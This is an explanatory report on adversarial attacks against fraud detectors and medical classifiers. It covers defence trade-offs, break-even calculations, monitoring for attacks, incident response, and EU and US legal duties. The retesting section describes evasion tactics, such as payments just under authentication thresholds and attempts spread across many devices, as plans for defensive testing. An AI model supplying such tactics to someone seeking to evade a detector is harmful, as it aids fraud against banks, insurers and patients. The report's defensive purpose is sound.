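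Adversarial training clearly helped on the loan dataset. Its gain on IEEE-CIS, from 0.412 to 0.453, is not much larger than the variation between the three runs. On both datasets, the hardened network scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary one did without an attack. Training on altered records may have made it a better detector in general, or the attack may have failed to find its weak points. FraudBench reports no scores for the hardened network on unaltered records, so its results can't show which explanation is right or whether the defence weakens detection when there is no attack.

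Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The attack moves each value by at most 0.1, so it pushes few values past the limit. Clipping also reduces unusually large amounts, which are often a sign of fraud, and this may be why the Sparkov score fell so far. A bank should still reject impossible records, such as a payment with two card types, because this doesn't affect honest customers, although it won't stop a thief who submits valid records.

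The ensemble did best on the 2013 payments, which include very few frauds, and failed on the other three datasets. Its 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is no better than random scoring. This is hard to explain, because the network alone still scored 0.412 and the attack uses gradients, which boosted trees don't have. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the network, but Carminati and colleagues' combined detector resisted evasion better than the other detectors they tested. A bank can't assume that several models are safer than one, so it has to test the combination it plans to use.

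### Limits, codes and reviewers

**Limits on attempts and feedback.** FRAUD-RLA learned slowly against the random forest when it controlled every feature, so a limit of a few hundred attempts would have prevented most of the damage. It defeated the neural network almost at once, so a limit would have come too late. Allagan and colleagues found that limiting the attacker's queries raised the share of phishing sites that resisted an attack with a two-unit budget by at most 8 percentage points.

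Limiting attempts on each card is not enough, because the thief moves to another card after a refusal. The bank also has to limit attempts per device, internet address and merchant, which can block honest customers who share an office network. It can withhold scores from shops and billing firms and word every refusal the same way, but then a customer who mistypes a security code is not told what went wrong.

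**Extra authentication.** Suppose a bank asks for a code on 2,000 payments a day, including 100 frauds of €200 each. If the code stops 90 of the frauds, it saves €18,000. If 5% of the 1,900 honest buyers give up, and each lost sale costs the bank and the shop a combined €20, they lose €1,900. In practice, fraud rates are much lower where European law requires such codes than on payments to other regions, although those payments may also be riskier for other reasons.

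The code does not protect against evasion if the bank asks for it only when the detector's score is high, because a thief who lowers the score also avoids the request. The bank can close this gap by asking for the code on fixed triggers, such as a new device or a first payment to a recipient. Codes do little against scams in which the customer makes the payment willingly.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that human investigators see only the most suspicious transactions, so a fraud that gets a low score never reaches them. Checking accepted payments at random finds few of these frauds. If a million accepted payments include 600 frauds, a random sample of 1,000 will contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers will find more if they check payments on which two different models disagree.

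### A daily budget

An invented example shows how to weigh the cost of hardening a fraud detector against its benefit. A bank faces 1,000 frauds a day, each worth €200. Its ordinary detector catches 80% of them when there is no attack and 40% under attack, while a hardened detector catches 76% and 65%, respectively.

| Day | Loss with the ordinary detector | Loss with the hardened detector | Effect of hardening |
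|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 200 × €200 = €40,000 | 240 × €200 = €48,000 | Costs €8,000 |
| Attacked | 600 × €200 = €120,000 | 350 × €200 = €70,000 | Saves €50,000 |

If q is the share of days with an attack, hardening pays when

50,000q > 8,000(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 8,000/58,000, or about 14%. That is roughly 50 days a year. The bank has to judge from its own records whether 50 days is plausible.

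| Changed assumption | Cost on a quiet day | Saving on an attacked day | Attacked days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8,000 | €50,000 | 14% |
| Hardened recall on a quiet day is 75% | €10,000 | €50,000 | 17% |
| Hardened recall under attack is 64% | €8,000 | €48,000 | 14% |
| Hardened recall under attack is 45% | €8,000 | €10,000 | 44% |
| Thieves submit twice as many frauds on attacked days | €8,000 | €100,000 | 7% |
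| 2,000 more false alarms every day, at €10 each | €28,000 | €30,000 | 48% |

Losing one percentage point of recall on quiet days raises the break-even share by about three points, whereas losing one under attack raises it by half a point. But the bank can measure quiet-day recall on its own confirmed frauds. The 65% recall under attack needs the most careful checking because it comes from a simulated attacker and could easily be wrong by 20 points. An overestimate of that size would triple the break-even share, and if recall under attack were no better than the ordinary detector's 40%, hardening would never break even.

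False alarms can also determine whether hardening is worthwhile. The artificial frauds that Paladini and colleagues used to defend against poisoning raised false alarms by 13% to 83%. If the invented bank had 10,000 false alarms a day, a rise of 13% would cost €13,000 a day and push the break-even share to 36%, while a rise of 83% would cost more than hardening saves on any day. The bank can compare two detectors fairly by setting their thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms, as Melo and colleagues' measure roughly does. Any drawback of hardening then appears as lower recall.

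If a bank can recognise an attack quickly, it can use its ordinary detector when there is no attack and switch to the hardened one when an attack begins, provided it has tested both in advance.

### When the cost falls on patients

A hospital can do the same calculation, but the drawback of a defence when there is no attack is harm to patients. A false alarm, for example, may lead to a drug or procedure the patient doesn't need.

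Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, show how large this cost can be. They trained small ensembles of neural networks to recognise abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They used two datasets, one with a single channel and four possible classifications, and the other with 12 channels and nine classifications. The simulated attacker knows everything about the networks and makes small changes to the signal. The table gives accuracy under the weakest version of the attack.

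| Recordings | Ordinary ensemble | Adversarial training | Attacked share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel, unaltered | 83.8% | 83.4% | |
| Single channel, attacked | 66.8% | 78.6% | 4% |
| Twelve channels, unaltered | 80.3% | 58.4% | |
| Twelve channels, attacked | 33.0% | 40.4% | 75% |

The last column applies the bank's break-even rule and counts every error equally. Adversarial training cost the single-channel ensemble almost nothing. On the 12-channel recordings it would reduce errors only if someone had altered about three quarters of them. Out of 1,000 unaltered recordings, the hardened ensemble would misread 416 and the ordinary one 197, so no hospital should use it. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that a network of limited size can't fit the more complex boundary that 12 channels require. (The hardened 12-channel ensemble has identical scores for two different kinds of attack,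 which suggests a copying error, so the 40.4% needs confirming.)

They also tried a defence that needs less computation, which trains the networks to rely on different features and gives each one different frequencies of the signal. Noise that fools one network is then less likely to fool the others in the same way, and the ensemble can pass cases to a clinician when its networks disagree. On unaltered 12-channel recordings, this ensemble was as accurate as the ordinary one. Its accuracy was only 24% under the weakest attack, but it was better at flagging predictions that might be wrong.

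Wiedeman and Wang count a result as good if the ensemble is either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. Under a somewhat stronger attack, 62% of the new ensemble's results were good, against 33% for the ordinary one. On unaltered recordings it did worse, with 72% against 78%, apparently because more of its correct answers were uncertain. The defence would also take up clinicians' time. In a simulation with half of the 12-channel recordings altered, the new ensemble left the fewest errors, but the simulation assumed that the hospital had enough clinicians and that they were always right.

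Newer studies of medical models report similar trade-offs. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), adversarial training reduced the success rate of evasion attacks by 58%, but training took about 1.8 times as long and accuracy on unaltered data fell. The best results came from combining adversarial training with filters such as image compression, which remove some of the noise. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) uses 150 test images to compare blurring, a vote over shifted copies of the image and a very short form of adversarial training. With so few images, a measured accuracy of 50% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to 58%, so the test can't distinguish between defences that differ by a few percentage points.

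Total accuracy also doesn't show which patients a defence harms. A hospital should count missed cases and false alarms separately for each diagnosis, and ask clinicians how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack. An insurer should count the valid claims that its model refuses after hardening but would have approved before, because patients bear the cost of those refusals and it doesn't appear in the insurer's fraud losses.

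### Retesting against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can stop a particular attack without making the model much safer. Many attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's error. Some defences flatten or hide that gradient, so these attacks fail even though damaging changes to the input still exist. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences of this kind stopped only weak attackers. A tester can check for this by adding an attack that needs no gradient, such as MOEVA. If it succeeds more often than the gradient attack under the same limits, the earlier result overstated the model's safety. FraudBench's hardened loan model would be worth testing this way because its score under attack is surprisingly high.

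*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a lightweight detector of altered records in linked data and tests it against a gradient attack by someone who knows its weights. The detector's ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 on one dataset as the attacker made larger changes, and it fell faster on another. The paper therefore recommends the detector as a first line of defence against attackers who don't know the weights, backed by a hardened model.

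Privacy defences should also be tested against attacks adapted to them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) adapted attacks that reconstruct training data to the defences they faced, and found that earlier tests had substantially underestimated the leaks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that, within a group of such defences, those that protected training data better tended to leave models more vulnerable to altered inputs. A hospital that adds protection against leaks should therefore also repeat its evasion tests.

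Dyrmishi and colleagues found that researchers seldom test defences for tabular data against attacks, so a bank will usually have to test them itself. It can give its testers the hardened detector, the limits on attempts and the rules for requesting a code, and let them plan around all three. If the bank allows five attempts an hour from each device, the testers should simulate a gang with 100 devices that makes four attempts an hour from each. If it requests a code for payments above €100, they should try payments of €95. A hospital that passes uncertain cases to clinicians should have its testers look for alterations that make all the networks give the same wrong answer.

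The budget should use the recall measured in this test instead of the earlier estimate. If recall is 50% rather than 65%, hardening saves the invented bank €20,000 on a day with an attack instead of €50,000, and it is worth its cost only if attacks occur on more than 29% of days. The bank must repeat the test whenever it retrains the detector, because a new version may have different weak points.

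## Detecting an attack in operation and meeting legal duties

Tests before release measure how well a model withstands simulated attacks. Once the model is in use, its owner has to detect real ones, which is hard because honest customers, busy clinics and software updates can also trigger any of the usual warning signs.

| Signal | How an attack could cause it | Harmless cause | What helps to tell them apart |
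|---|---|---|---|
| Many scores just below the threshold | Thieves adjust payments until they pass | A new model version, or holiday spending | Moving the threshold and seeing whether the cluster follows |
| A burst of small payments | Card testing, or building up a harmless history | A charity appeal or a new parking app | The number of cards per device, and the share of wrong security codes |
| One provider's codes become more expensive | Upcoding | A new specialist or sicker patients | The charts, and whether similar providers changed too |
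| Two models disagree more often | Inputs designed to fool one of them | Habits have changed since the older model's training | Whether the disputed cases share a device, recipient or provider |
| More chargebacks on past payments | Approved frauds coming to light | A shop that failed to deliver its goods | The reason for each dispute, and the age of the payments |

Suppose a bank approves payments that score below 0.70, and about 400 a day score between 0.68 and 0.70. If payments were independent, the count would typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400, so a day with 480 would stand out. Real payments cluster, so the bank should compare the 480 with the spread in its own past daily counts.

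The bank can then lower the threshold to 0.68 for a week at a random half of its merchants, which adds about 200 reviews a day. Honest customers don't know the threshold and won't react. If the excess moves to just below 0.68 at those merchants, somebody is probably adjusting payments after each refusal. If it doesn't move, the bank has learned less, because a thief who relies on a surrogate model may not react within a week.

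Monitoring provider codes is difficult because it involves many comparisons, and some will look unusual by chance. An insurer that monitors 2,000 clinics and flags any monthly result that would occur by chance one time in 100 will flag about 20 innocent clinics every month. It should respond to a flag by reviewing some of the clinic's charts, not by stopping payment.

Chargebacks arrive late, so the bank has to compare payments of the same age. These invented figures are chargebacks per 10,000 payments.

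| Month of payment | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| February | 4 | 7 | |
| March | 7 | | |

January has the highest total so far, but March is the month to worry about.

### Reviewing a random sample of approvals

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an attack from those caused by natural shifts in the data. The signals in the table respond to both. To find out whether more fraud is getting through, a bank can investigate a random sample of approved payments, including those with the lowest scores. Every approved payment has the same chance of selection, so the result doesn't depend on the detector's scores.

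The sample has to be large because fraud is rare:

payments to review = frauds you want to find / share of approvals that are fraudulent

At a fraud rate of 0.1%, the bank must review 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 approvals to expect 10 frauds. The next table shows how well samples of different sizes would reveal that the rate had doubled to 0.2%. The bank raises an alarm when it finds so many frauds that chance alone would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

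| Approvals reviewed | Frauds expected at 0.1% | Frauds that raise an alarm | Chance of noticing a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 40 | Over 99% |

At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people. Asking customers to confirm payments through the bank's app is much cheaper, but some won't answer, a money mule will lie, and a scam victim may still believe the payment was a good idea. Investigators should therefore check some confirmed payments too.

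The bank can also review more of the payments that scored close to the threshold, provided it corrects for this when estimating total fraud. Suppose one million approvals include 1,000 frauds, and 700 of them are among the 50,000 payments with the highest scores. Reviewing 5,000 payments from that group and 5,000 from the rest would find about 72 frauds, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 10,000 approvals. The bank would then multiply the frauds found in the first group by 10 and those found in the second by 190, because it reviewed one payment in 10 and one in 190. It shouldn't skip the second group, because a successful attacker's payments may be there.

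A rise in missed fraud doesn't prove that someone is attacking the model. The bank should compare the missed fraud with the fraud the detector caught.

| Month | Frauds caught | Frauds missed, estimated from the sample | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| More fraud of the usual kind | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Detector has become less effective | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

In the last row, thieves may be deliberately evading the detector, or a new kind of fraud may have appeared that was not designed to evade it. Refused payments that closely resemble the missed frauds would point to deliberate evasion.

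Insurers can do the same by checking paid claims against patients' charts. A hospital can have clinicians review a random sample of patients with low scores and compare the patients' test results with the laboratory's own copies.

### What to do, in order

Once the evidence of an attack is strong enough to act on, the order of repairs matters because some repairs destroy evidence needed for later ones.

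1. Contain the attack. A bank can block the cards, accounts and devices involved and lower payment limits for similar cases. A hospital that switches off a compromised alert must tell the staff which checks to do by hand.
2. Preserve the logs before anyone changes the system. They should include the inputs as they arrived, the aggregated features, the score, the threshold, the model version and what the reviewer did. If the bank hasn't saved a card's 30-day total as it stood at the time, it may be unable to reproduce the score. For a language model, the logs should include the full prompt, the retrieved documents and every tool call.
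3. Fall back to fixed rules or an earlier model. The earlier model may have the same weakness, so someone should first run the known attacks through it. A team that can review 1,000 payments a day also needs to know in advance how many the old rules would flag.
4. Trace the people affected. The bank rescores approvals from before the first known fraud and looks for shared devices and recipients. The hospital lists every patient whose score used an altered entry, and also patients who lost a bed or an appointment to someone with a false score.
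5. Correct the records. This includes fraud labels, customers' payment histories, and copies of a false diagnosis that have reached other hospitals or insurers.
6. Retrain on vetted data, and repeat the attack on the new model before releasing it.
7. Notify regulators, customers and patients.

Notification is last in the list because it depends on facts from the earlier steps, but legal deadlines may pass long before retraining is finished. Someone should therefore start drafting the first notice on the day the attack is discovered.

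### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a clinic that is entitled to submit claims but picks its codes to suit the model. The article sets no maximum evasion rate and prescribes no test. Nolte and colleagues found legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article, and hope that technical standards will address them.

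Most fraud detectors fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes models that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A detector that scores payments doesn't assess creditworthiness, so this entry wouldn't cover it even without the exception. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk.

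Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but a lender may still use the system's output when assessing credit. There is no such exception for health and life insurance. A pricing model with a built-in fraud check is high-risk, but a separate fraud system is not. The Commission issued this draft in May 2026 and could still change its interpretation.

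The results for health care can look arbitrary. According to examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a health insurer's system for deciding whether a claim is valid isn't high-risk under the insurance entry, but a public authority's system that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud is, even if a person makes the final decision.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties start |
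|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud detector | No | |
| Credit scoring model for ordinary loans | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Health insurer's claims model | No, under the insurance entry | |
| Health insurance pricing model | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authority's fraud flags on benefit applications | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency department triage without clinical assessment | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
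| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July and postponed the duties, partly because technical standards were late. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. A private hospital that buys a triage system in 2027 should require the Article 15 measures in its contract, since the law may never impose them on that system.

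For banks, payment firms and most insurers, the more immediate law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers their computer systems generally, including fraud detectors. Firms must manage technology risks, test the systems behind important functions at least once a year, and control their dependence on outside suppliers. Regulators also select some firms for a simulated attack on their live systems, normally every three years. DORA lists tests such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. It doesn't name evasion or poisoning tests, though a bank could include its fraud detector in a simulated attack.

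Under DORA, a firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second. Tampering with a bank's training database would clearly be an incident. It is less clear whether a thief causes one by submitting well-chosen payments through the normal channel, because the bank's systems work as designed. A bank should decide with its lawyers in advance how it would classify such a case.

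A hospital may have a separate duty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Both theft and unlawful alteration of personal data count as breaches under the GDPR. The hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. These duties don't apply to hospitals or to software that isn't legally a device, which includes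 some tools that advise doctors and show the basis for the advice. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices mentions poisoning and evasion, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to most health care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They must assess risks to electronic patient information, control and record access to it, protect it from improper alteration, and plan for emergencies. These duties cover tampering by an intruder, such as changing a blood result or a training label, but they don't require anyone to test how a model responds to the changed value. If the intrusion is a reportable breach, the organisation must tell patients within 60 days of discovering it, and must notify the government within the same period if it affects 500 people or more.

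The health department proposed a stricter rule in January 2025. Some safeguards are currently "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an alternative, or sometimes omit them, if it documents a good reason. The proposal would end this category and require an inventory of technology, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The department has since moved the expected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the proposal as a long-term action, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). These dates are only projections, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes. Hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime. The Change Healthcare attack, which began at a login without a second proof of identity, is a good reason to do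 more than that rule requires.

In April 2026, banking supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring it for deterioration, having independent experts challenge it, and validating suppliers' models even when the supplier withholds the code. Reviewing randomly chosen approvals fits the first recommendation well. But the guidance lists changes in products, clients, data and markets as reasons for monitoring, not adversaries who adapt to the model.

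The guidance also has limited force and scope. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bank's own controls have to cover what the guidance excludes, which is generative and agentic AI (such as a language model that summarises fraud cases) and simple fixed rules (which a bank may depend on during an attack).

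### What NIST's guidance adds

The most detailed official vocabulary for these attacks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* notes that the guidelines began as voluntary.

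The taxonomy is a catalogue, so an organisation can't comply with it as it would with a law, but can use it to find gaps in a test plan. For a claims model, the insurer might write down "evasion by a billing firm that sees every decision but not the model" and check whether anyone has tested that. It would do the same for poisoning, data leakage and any language model that reads appeal letters.

| Practice | Nearest legal duty | What the law leaves to the owner |
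|---|---|---|
| Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change | Risk assessments under DORA and HIPAA | Whether to consider attacks on the model at all |
| Testing evasion and poisoning | Article 15, for high-risk systems only | Which attacks to run and what result is acceptable |
| Retesting against an attacker who knows the defence | General security testing under DORA | Whether to do it |
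| Measuring what a model reveals about patients | Data protection law and HIPAA | Which attack to use and how much leakage is too much |

None of these laws sets a numerical requirement for any of the four practices, so a bank can meet its duties under DORA with a detector whose evasion rate nobody has ever measured. The argument against numerical requirements is that attacks change faster than legislation and that a fixed test would encourage suppliers to prepare for that test alone. This is a good reason not to write a particular attack into law, but a much less convincing reason not to make owners choose a test, explain the choice and disclose the result to buyers. The AI Act moves in that direction, because Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested it.

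### Who bears the loss

The rules on losses generally ask whether the customer authorised the payment, and seldom how the thief got it past the detector.

| Error | Who usually bears the loss first | What can shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with stolen card details | The card's bank or the merchant | Whether the buyer passed an authentication check |
| Transfer by a deceived customer | The customer, or the banks where the law requires a refund | National rules, and the customer's own carelessness |
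| False health claim paid | The insurer | Recovery from the provider |
| Valid health claim denied | The patient | A successful appeal |
| Wrong treatment | The patient | A claim against the hospital or manufacturer |

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to pay up to €50 if they lost their card, and the whole amount if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. US law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50. After refunding a customer, the bank may recover the money from the merchant under the card network's rules, which often make the merchant pay for fraudulent remote payments if it skipped authentication.

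Customers who are tricked into making a payment have less protection because they authorised it, but Britain is an exception. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most victims of domestic bank-transfer scams, up to a limit initially set at £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the receiving bank now has a reason to look for mule accounts.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of defences. If merchants bear 80% of the losses on a kind of remote fraud, a bank that prevents €50,000 of it saves itself only €10,000. In the invented budget for hardening a detector, the bank would then have reason to reject a defence that has a net benefit for all parties combined. An assessor should ask who would bear each loss before accepting a bank's calculation of what a defence is worth. A bank that buys its detector should also check whether the contract caps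 the supplier's liability far below the possible losses.

An insurer that pays false claims can try to recover the money from the provider, and may pass on what it can't recover through higher premiums. To win compensation, a patient harmed by a wrong score usually has to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That may depend on what the model displayed at the time and whether the doctor relied on it. If the hospital overwrote the model's logs while repairing the system, the patient may never be able to prove the case.
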